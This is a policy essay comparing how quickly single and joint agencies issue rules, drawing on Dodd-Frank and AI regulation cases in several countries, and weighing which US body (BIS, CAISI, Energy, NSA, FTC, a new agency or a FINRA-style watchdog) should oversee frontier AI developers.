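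These counts don't separate joint rules from single-agency ones, but joint rulemaking probably doesn't explain most of the lateness. Freeman and Rossi report that the entire US government issued 139 joint rules in 2010, or 3.9% of all its rules, so it is very unlikely that all 149 missed deadlines were for joint rules. Many agencies must have been late with rules they could write alone.

One reason is that agencies face few consequences for missing deadlines. Gersen explains that courts generally uphold a rule issued after the deadline, unless Congress specified a penalty. Congress can cut an agency's budget, but that also hurts the agency's other work. A few environmental laws have a stronger remedy, known as a *hammer*. If the agency does nothing by the deadline, a rule that Congress has already written takes effect.

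The Volcker Rule shows that joint rulemaking can be slow. It bars banks from trading for their own profit, with exceptions, and limits their stakes in hedge funds. Congress told the three main bank regulators to write a rule together. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and most other derivatives, had to coordinate with them so that all the rules would be comparable.

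The deadline for the final rule was October 2011. Four of the five agencies published a proposal that month, and the CFTC followed in January 2012. All five adopted the final rule on 10 December 2013, almost 26 months late and nearly 41 months after President Obama signed the act.

For comparison, Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that American rules with a large economic effect take about two and a half years. The Volcker Rule took 11 months longer, but that difference doesn't measure the delay caused by coordination between agencies. Banks fought the rule hard, the agencies received about 18,000 comments, and JPMorgan's loss of some $6 billion on trades in London in 2012 reopened the argument over which trades the rule should allow. The two durations are also measured from different starting points, since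 Public Citizen counts from the first time an agency lists a rule in its published plans.

A rule on bankers' pay, from the same act, is stronger evidence that vetoes cause delay. Several regulators must issue it together, and it was due in 2011. They proposed versions in 2011 and 2016. Some of them tried again in 2024, when the rule was 13 years late, but without the Federal Reserve and the SEC. The president and the Treasury Secretary pressed the agencies to finish the Volcker Rule by the end of 2013, while the pay rule never had that much pressure behind it for long.

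Letting agencies work separately did not reliably make them faster. Congress divided the market for swaps, a kind of derivative, between the CFTC and the SEC. They had to consult each other and agree on some definitions, but each wrote most of its rules on its own. The CFTC had most of its rules in place by 2013, while the SEC was still finishing major ones in 2019. Neither could take over the other's part of the market, so neither had much to gain from finishing first.

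The separate rules were also less consistent with each other. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that coordination on the Volcker Rule produced one common rule, but that the swaps rules did not always match. Companies and foreign regulators complained about the differences. Regulators told GAO that they had largely harmonised a later set of swaps rules, on how much collateral traders must post. Some other Dodd-Frank rules were still unfinished in December 2016, more than six years after the act.

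### Joint rules can be quick

A joint rule on cars, however, suggests that differences between agencies need not cause delay. In May 2009 President Obama announced that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would together set standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy. The two agencies worked under different laws and used different methods and computer models. They proposed a rule that September and published the final version the following May. The EPA normally takes almost four years to issue a rule with a large economic effect, according to Legal Planet.

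That comparison makes the joint rule look faster than it was, because much of the bargaining happened before the measured period began. The big carmakers had already agreed not to sue, partly because they would otherwise have faced three sets of standards, including California's. Still, the case shows that two agencies can work quickly if the president wants the rule and the industry prefers one set of standards to several.

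The broader studies disagree about how slow ordinary rulemaking is. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes research that found a median of only twelve months. Public Citizen's figure is an average for expensive rules, and a few very slow rules can raise an average a lot. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* links delay to high economic stakes, an extra early round of public comment, and studies of the effect on small firms. Expensive rules that went through both the extra comment round and the small-firm studies averaged 4.7 years.

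None of these studies sorts rules by how many agencies had to agree. Even a study that did would be hard to interpret, because legislators don't divide power among agencies at random. Freeman and Rossi describe a model in which the House, the Senate and the president each want something different. No existing agency acting alone would produce a policy that all three could accept, but two agencies bargaining with each other might. Requiring agencies to agree could then slow the rule but speed up the law behind it, and without that requirement there might be no rule at all.

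### How the AI cases compare

In the table, a government counts as one body and its legislature as another. The table includes only bodies whose agreement was formally necessary, although others may have had an informal veto.

| Case | First proposal | Binding force | Bodies that had to agree | Documented conflict | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey of AI developers | October 2023 | January 2024 | 1: BIS | None known | President's 90-day deadline |
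| US regular reporting rule | September 2024 | Never | 1: BIS | None known | Change of president |
| US letter to Anthropic | None | June 2026 | 1: Commerce | Rival advisers to the president | Report of a security flaw |
| US rule on chips in foreign data centres | February 2026 (withdrawn draft) | November 2026 | Number unclear | Commerce and Treasury | Policy on China and foreign investment |
| EU duties for frontier models | June 2023 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | 2: Parliament and Council | Three governments and Parliament | ChatGPT, lobbying by developers |
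| German law on AI authorities | September 2025 | July 2026 | 2: government and parliament | Data protection authorities wanted a larger role | Collapse of the coalition, before the draft |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 7: CAC and six others | None public | ChatGPT, weak economy |
| China's AI law | 2023 | Not yet | 2: State Council and legislature | None public | Wish to catch up with American AI |
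| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 2020 | January 2026 (fines from 2027 at the earliest) | 2: parliament, and government for the decree | Communications regulator planned its own law | End of parliament's term, martial law |
| Taiwan's AI Basic Act | July 2024 | January 2026 (binds only the government) | 1: legislature | Parties seem to have disagreed over the lead body | Unknown |
| Britain's promised law | July 2024 | Not yet | 2: government and Parliament | None clear | Relations with Washington, copyright |
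| Canada's AI bill | June 2022 | Never | 1: Parliament | None between ministries | End of the parliamentary session |

The American chip rule is the only case in which a fight between agencies probably caused a substantial delay. Taiwan's change of ministry and the dispute in Germany may each have caused a delay of some months. South Korea's communications regulator announced its rival plan after parliament had passed the AI Basic Act, so the plan can't have delayed the Act or sped it up.

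All six cases with a well-documented conflict over who should be in charge ended in something binding, compared with only two of the six without one. The other four were the US reporting rule, which failed, and China's AI law, Britain and Canada, which have gone the longest without a result. Taken at face value, this would mean that conflict helps.

More likely, officials fight over rules that are about to matter. A ministry gains little by arguing over a bill that the government may never publish. Conflict may therefore be a sign that a binding rule is close, even if it does nothing to bring the rule forward. Secrecy also distorts the comparison. China's seven signatories may have argued fiercely in private, in which case the table puts their measures in the wrong group.

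The number of bodies that must sign a rule is, by itself, a poor predictor of delay. The Chinese measures needed seven signatures and took four months. BIS never finished its reporting rule, even though it needed no other agency's signature. China's leaders can order all seven bodies to settle their disagreements, and the calculation for independent agencies doesn't account for that power.

There is better evidence that government bodies can move quickly when they are free to act alone. BIS sent its survey within three months of the president's order, and Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models in a day because its letter needed no approval from other departments. US states can also act alone, and California's law took effect in January 2026 while Congress was still arguing. But none of these cases was clearly a race between regulators. Commerce officials may have wanted to reassert themselves,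 since they sent the letter ten days after the June order favoured the NSA, but the reported security flaw explains the timing better.

### Elections, industry and security incidents

Changes of government explain more of the delays than agency conflicts do. An election ended the American reporting project, the collapse of a coalition delayed Germany's law, and bills lapsed in South Korea and Canada when parliamentary terms or sessions ended. Three more months of bargaining between agencies may delay a rule by only three months, or may push it past an election and end it. Conflict could then contribute to a failure that everyone attributes to the election. That may have happened where officials kept their disagreements private, but there is no public sign of it in BIS's case.

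Industry pressure often changes what a rule requires as well as when it starts. South Korea's Act took effect on schedule, but its fines did not. In the EU, lobbying helped weaken the duties on most models. Companies can also exploit conflict between agencies by supporting whichever would be more lenient. Freeman and Rossi warn of this, though they also think coordination can make it harder. Lobbying may therefore be partly responsible for a delay that looks like the result of agency conflict.

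Security incidents usually speed up government action. Mythos led to the June order in the United States, and the report about Fable 5 led to the letter. An alarming incident makes it harder for any official to defend waiting. It also tends to bring in more agencies, each with a reason to want a role, so the same incident can both cause conflict between agencies and make them act faster.

Trade concerns have both delayed binding rules and sped them up. British ministers held back partly to stay on good terms with Washington, while worries about China helped push the American chip rule through. Commerce and the Treasury disagreed about how to balance security against exports and investment. Even if their disagreement delayed the rule, putting one department in charge might only have moved the argument inside that department.

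Twelve cases can't separate all these causes. Four are from the US, the cases span very different political systems, and several have more than one plausible explanation. They do show that conflict doesn't always cause long delays, since several contested rules took effect within two or three years, and that having a single responsible body doesn't guarantee a quick result. But there are too few cases to detect a three-month effect, in either direction, on a typical AI rule.

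A more convincing test would follow many rules of similar cost and difficulty, some needing approval from one agency and others from several, and record when the agencies disagreed. The Dodd-Frank rules would be a good place to start, because they share a statute and a starting date. There probably won't be enough frontier AI rules for such a test for years.

### What a fast rule can cost

Comparing rules by the date they became binding also ignores large differences between them. Taiwan's Act took about 18 months but imposes no obligations on companies. Commerce's letter was the fastest measure in the table, but it lasted 18 days and relied on a doubtful reading of export law.

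Two agencies can act quickly and still take years to settle which of them has the power to act, as an older case shows. In 2007 the CFTC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) each accused the same trader, Brian Hunter, of manipulating natural gas prices. FERC later fined Hunter $30 million. Washington Examiner's *An Inter-Agency Turf War Winds Up In Federal Court* reports that the CFTC then supported Hunter's appeal because it believed that only it had power over the trades. In 2013, almost six years after the agencies made their accusations, the court agreed with the CFTC and threw out FERC's fine.

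Slow bargaining can improve a rule. The two agencies behind the car standards pooled their data, corrected parts of their models and gave carmakers a single system for compliance. If a trade office and a security agency had to agree on a rule for AI, they might catch each other's mistakes, such as a threshold that is easy to measure but misses the dangerous models. They might also settle on vague wording that lets both claim victory and leaves developers to guess what it means.

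Requiring several agencies to sign a rule can also make it harder to undo. A single agency can propose to repeal its own rule as soon as its leaders change, but several agencies have to agree again, or at least accept that their rules will no longer match. This protection depends on the agencies' independence from one another. The five agencies that wrote the Volcker Rule loosened it in 2019, once President Trump's appointees led all of them. Most of the American bodies that now deal with frontier AI answer directly to the president, so a joint rule among them would be easier to undo than one signed by more independent agencies.

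## Which kind of body is best placed to set the rules?

In the United States, the offices that understand frontier models best can't compel developers to do anything, and the offices with legal power over companies have few people who can test a model. A new law could give the experts more power, give the enforcers more engineers, or create a body with both.

The body that sets the rules needs the technical skill to examine a model, access to classified information about weapons and hacking, and legal power over developers. It should be independent of the companies and, as far as possible, of politicians who want a particular result. It should be open enough for outsiders to check its work. It should not also be responsible for promoting the AI industry, because finding a model dangerous would then count against its own success.

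Congress can give an agency legal power in a single statute, but making the agency independent of the president became much harder in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably applies to any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI agency wouldn't share.

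Congress can still require a minimum number of commissioners for a vote, or a majority too large for the president's party to reach alone. But these requirements can only stop an agency from acting. A president who wanted a weak AI regulator could prevent it from doing anything by leaving enough seats empty.

The table gives rough judgements about the American candidates. The last candidate is an industry-funded watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers.

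| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Power over developers | Independence | Openness | Free of a duty to promote AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control office (BIS) | Low for models | Good | Strong where foreigners are involved | Low | Low | No, as part of Commerce |
| Testing institute (CAISI) | High | Some | None | Low | Low since June | No, as part of Commerce |
| Energy Department | High, mainly in weapons and computing | Very good | None | Low | Mixed | No |
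| NSA | High in hacking | Very good | None | Low | Very low | Yes, but it uses the models |
| FTC | Low | Little | Broad, but mostly after harm | Low from the president | High | Yes |
| New agency | Depends on hiring | Needs clearances | Whatever Congress grants | Low from the president, higher from industry | High if the law requires it | Yes |
| FINRA-style body | High if it pays enough | Needs clearances | None without a statute | Higher from the president, lower from industry | Mixed | Officially, but its members sell AI |

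### The senators' four options

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King set out an early version of this choice. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office called their proposal the first congressional framework to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the models were general-purpose or meant for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology. Developers would notify an overseer before training and need a licence before release.

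The senators didn't choose the overseer. The text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) lists four possibilities:

| Option in 2024 | The senators' reason | Taken up since |
|---|---|---|
| New interagency body | Combines several agencies' expertise | None of the main bills, though the unpublished 2026 framework also spreads the work among officials |
| Commerce Department | Can use both NIST and BIS | Romney's own bill, then the FRONTIER Act |
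| Energy Department | Supercomputers, national laboratories, experience with secrets | S. 2938 |
| New agency | The risks don't fit existing agencies | The bill from Sanders and Casar |

The model for the interagency body was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies. The senators didn't suggest the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security, though members of Congress have since proposed both.

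Romney settled on Commerce that December. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed official. As in the interagency option, other agencies would have taken part. Eight bodies, including the NSA and the nuclear weapons agency, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside normal government pay scales. This staffing plan was much more detailed than that of the FRONTIER Act, which described its office in one line. But Romney was about to retire, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

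### Two offices in the Commerce Department

BIS can act quickly, as it showed when it cut off Anthropic's models, and it already has investigators and knows who buys advanced chips. Its main weakness is that export law gives it little power over an American company's release to American customers. Congress could extend that power, and BIS could ask CAISI to test the models. But BIS is used to deciding individual cases in private, which works better for judging a shipment of chips to a suspect buyer than for writing general rules for an industry.

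CAISI's supporters want to build on its existing engineering staff. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require developers to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a "CAISI+" that would also coordinate the response to an AI crisis.

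Either plan needs much more money. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts a top AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's regular $10 million budget would pay for about ten of them, with nothing left for computers. Transformer reports that House members tried to authorise more in June, but a procedural rule limited the figure to $20 million.

Another concern is that CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. ControlAI, a campaign group, would make it an independent agency with authority over developers whose models exceed compute thresholds and ability benchmarks. Thomas would keep it in the department because he thinks regulators now follow the party in power wherever they are housed. He would split its work, leaving standards and the assessment of foreign models with NIST and giving a separate Commerce office the job of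 supervising developers.

Thomas is right about presidents, but a Commerce Secretary who gets credit for exports and investment has a reason to go easy on developers even when the president has no view.

### Energy, State, War or the NSA

Some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department. Transformer's sources said the reason was Commerce's mission to promote growth. The CAISI bill that the Science Committee advanced in June would only order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST while keeping it within Commerce.

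The Department of Energy has the best claim of the three. Its laboratories have large computers and decades of experience with weapons secrets. Thomas objects that the department lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The department also promotes AI. It has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Moving CAISI there would take it from one department with a promotional mission to another. The government could still use the laboratories to test models for nuclear or biological dangers without letting the department decide which models developers may release.

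The State Department could help negotiate agreements under which countries accept one another's tests, but it has little experience of examining models. The Department of War has more technical staff, but it is a major customer of AI developers, so a tester there would be judging its own department's suppliers. It has also fought Anthropic in court over limits on military use.

The NSA has a similar conflict. It hacks foreign computers, so it may want to use a model that alarms a regulator. Its skill in hacking is also of little use for understanding biological weapons.

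Secrecy is a separate objection. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued in May that a review by intelligence officials, designed with the companies under review, would be no better than relying on chief executives' judgement. A fellow featured in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the June order sets no criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and that outside experts can't correct mistakes in classified tests. The fellow proposes letting qualified federally funded research centres assess the tests and having NIST publish the criteria.

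Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest a way to use secret information without giving an intelligence agency control. (Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer.) A small group with security clearances would tell the testers about threats but wouldn't write the tests. The results would be divided into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want to define these levels before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. This seems a better use of the NSA than putting it in charge.

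### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known precedent for separating promotion from safety is the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress told it both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to license the plants. In 1961 the commission tried to separate the two jobs internally by having its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the manager who ran its development programmes. Canada's proposed AI commissioner would have had a similar arrangement inside the innovation ministry.

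It didn't satisfy the critics. At hearings that began in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the commission's safety assumptions. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the commission. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Reactor research and nuclear weapons went to another new agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The government wanted to end the conflict of interest, but after the 1973 oil crisis it also wanted a single agency for energy research.

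The NRC has critics on both sides. President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator, whose staff had come from the old one. Other critics think separation made the NRC too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but give it no credit for cheap electricity. They point out that it approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012.

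That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because growth in demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates were high, building costs had soared, and for most of those years no company applied to build a reactor. But politicians of both parties have accepted some of the complaint. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

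The case for separation is somewhat weaker for AI, because Commerce doesn't develop frontier models, whereas the old commission did develop reactors. Still, the precedent supports moving the regulator out from under a chief who also promotes the industry, though it shows that renaming an agency doesn't change how its staff think. It also suggests giving a safety regulator deadlines, so that it can't avoid blame by never deciding.

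### A new agency or the FTC

A new agency could have the right mission and powers from the start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Under Anthropic's framework (2026), developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency that could act on them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse the company of trying to protect its lead. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can, but it is more a reason to set the threshold carefully than to have no agency.

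The time needed to set up a new independent agency is a bigger problem. Thomas thinks it could take years, and calls this the hardest option to get through Congress. It needn't take that long if the agency inherits staff. The NRC opened about 100 days after Ford signed the law creating it because it took over people who already did the work. CAISI's staff could likewise form the core of an AI agency, although it is far smaller than the staff the NRC inherited.

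The FTC already exists and has no duty to promote AI. It can sue a company for deceiving customers, which could cover a developer that broke its own published safety plan. But it has few people who could examine a frontier model, and it usually acts after harm has occurred. It also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, argues that the FTC's penalties are too small to deter the largest companies. It contrasts them with the Food and Drug Administration's power to keep a drug off the market. Congress could give the FTC similar power over models, but that would mean building a new AI regulator inside an agency with another job. The FTC is better suited to enforcing honest disclosure than to setting a compute threshold.

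### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA. In *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Eastland and Cook wrote that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The watchdog would report to the SEC, as FINRA does.

Thomas had proposed such a body in April, and Google followed in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted it operating before the end of the year. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

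A body of this kind is private, but in Thomas's account, companies must join it, and its rules bind them by law once a government supervisor has approved them. A company can appeal a decision to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The United States already uses this model for stockbrokers, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

The main advantage of such a body is that it could pay for scarce engineers without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. Thomas would fund it with a levy on companies that provide computing power. A 0.25% levy on Anthropic's compute spending alone, at its level in the third quarter of 2026, would raise about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's regular funding.

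Thomas also thinks a private board would restore some of the independence that *Slaughter* removed, because the president couldn't dismiss its members. But a president who controlled the board's government supervisor would still have plenty of influence, because in Thomas's design the supervisor could veto board members, would have to approve the budget and could edit rules.

Critics worry more about the companies' influence. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, finds some grounds for this worry in FINRA's record. A former enforcement chief said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the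 companies whose debts they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

The FINRA comparison also makes it easy to overlook how few members an AI watchdog would have. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget or elections. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Each would be a large part of any AI watchdog's membership, and two or three could easily act together.

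Thomas replies that rivals would want one another inspected, and that independent members should outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) If the body failed to write a rule the supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could write it. These protections are useful, but he would also require most of the industry members to support each new independent member, which would let the companies reject anyone they expected to be tough. The supervisor or an outside panel could choose the independent members instead.

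A FINRA-style body would still need a competent government office to supervise it, so someone must still choose which office. Thomas notes that the SEC knows how to oversee such bodies but can't evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests Commerce, Treasury or Energy, while Thomas prefers the part of CAISI that he would separate from NIST. Congress might reasonably ask whether it should give the money and power directly to the supervising office. Thomas answers that Congress never lets civil servants earn $1 million a year but has allowed private bodies to pay market salaries.

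The courts may also limit how fast a private body could act. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI watchdog might likewise need a government official's approval before it could halt a dangerous model.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a clear timetable for making them compulsory. Without a timetable, a company could leave as soon as it disliked a result. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported in October that Clayton might let the industry set up its own body. The committee that companies plan to open in January under their accord with Trump could become that body, but no statute backs it.

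### Are existing laws and audits enough?

Some officials think the government can manage without a new regulator. Curi reports that Scott Kupor and others in the administration see outside audits and reports to company boards as an alternative to traditional oversight, because of their consequences under securities law. A board that received an alarming audit and hid it from investors could face a fraud case, and shareholders could sue directors who ignored it. These legal risks give companies a reason to take audits seriously.

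But securities law protects investors, so a company can tell them honestly that its model might cause a disaster and then release it anyway. Privately held companies also have far fewer duties to disclose. And auditors need a standard to check against. If a company writes its own safety plan, an audit can show that the company followed the plan but not that the plan was good enough.

SCSP, a think tank on technology and security, makes a broader version of the argument. It favours regulating uses of AI through the agencies that already know each field. A medical regulator probably understands a diagnostic tool better than a central AI office would. This approach works less well for a general model that could help a user attack a hospital, a bank and a power grid, because no single regulator would see all the dangers and each might expect another to act. Google accepts this distinction. It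 would rely on existing law for everyday chatbots but wants a special body for frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that, in doing so, the company is helping to decide which harms deserve a regulator.

The task force doesn't seem sure that existing law is enough. Its charter proposes studying whether developers should have a legal duty to report hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Unless a law requires a company to report an accident, prosecutors can't punish it for failing to do so.

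### Dividing the job

Congress could divide the tasks among several bodies. It could write the principle into law, for example that the rules should cover any model able to contribute to mass casualties. A technical office would then choose and revise the compute threshold, and another body would enforce the rules.

The threshold is the part that most needs to be separate from a legislature's timetable. The MIRI (2024) response to the Romney framework, from a research group that worries about losing control of advanced AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Over two years, that is three halvings:

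10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25×10²⁵

Two years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, training an equally capable one might therefore take only about an eighth as many. Romney's bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and even a prompt vote would have come late. MIRI wanted the regulator itself to be able to change the threshold. Thomas would give this power to the government supervisor in a FINRA-style system, because existing members would otherwise decide which competitors had to join and pay.

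Such a division has failed in workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets and enforces limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, while a research institute in another department recommends what they should be. Most of the limits still date from the early 1970s, although the institute has recommended stricter ones for many chemicals. Expert advice evidently isn't enough if the regulator can ignore it indefinitely.

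Air pollution law is a better model. Congress requires standards that protect public health, the Environmental Protection Agency sets the specific limits, and the states do much of the enforcement. The agency must review the main standards every five years. It often misses that deadline, but campaigners can sue to make it finish. Politics can still affect the limits. In 2011 President Obama told the agency to withdraw a stricter ozone limit it was ready to issue.

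Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the funding as well as the tasks. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay to write the safety standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutions with a public purpose would evaluate the models. Companies would have to commit both funding and access to their models for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This deals with capture better than counting seats on a board, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say which official would stop a release.

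Besides permission to share company secrets, a divided system needs a common definition of a covered model and test records that an enforcer can rely on in court. The enforcer also needs enough time to act on the test results. If a law lets a developer release its model 30 days after submitting it, and the tester reports a serious danger on day 28, the enforcer has two days to understand the evidence and act. The law could prevent this by extending the deadline automatically whenever the tester reports a danger.

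OpenAI's plan carries the same risk as the FRONTIER Act. As Khan warns, Congress could cancel state laws before the federal system is ready.

Finally, someone must be able to stop a dangerous release while the others are still deciding. A joint committee would probably be too slow. The law could let one official order a short halt. The official would have to publish the reasons as far as secrecy allows, and the order would lapse unless the technical office confirmed the danger within days.
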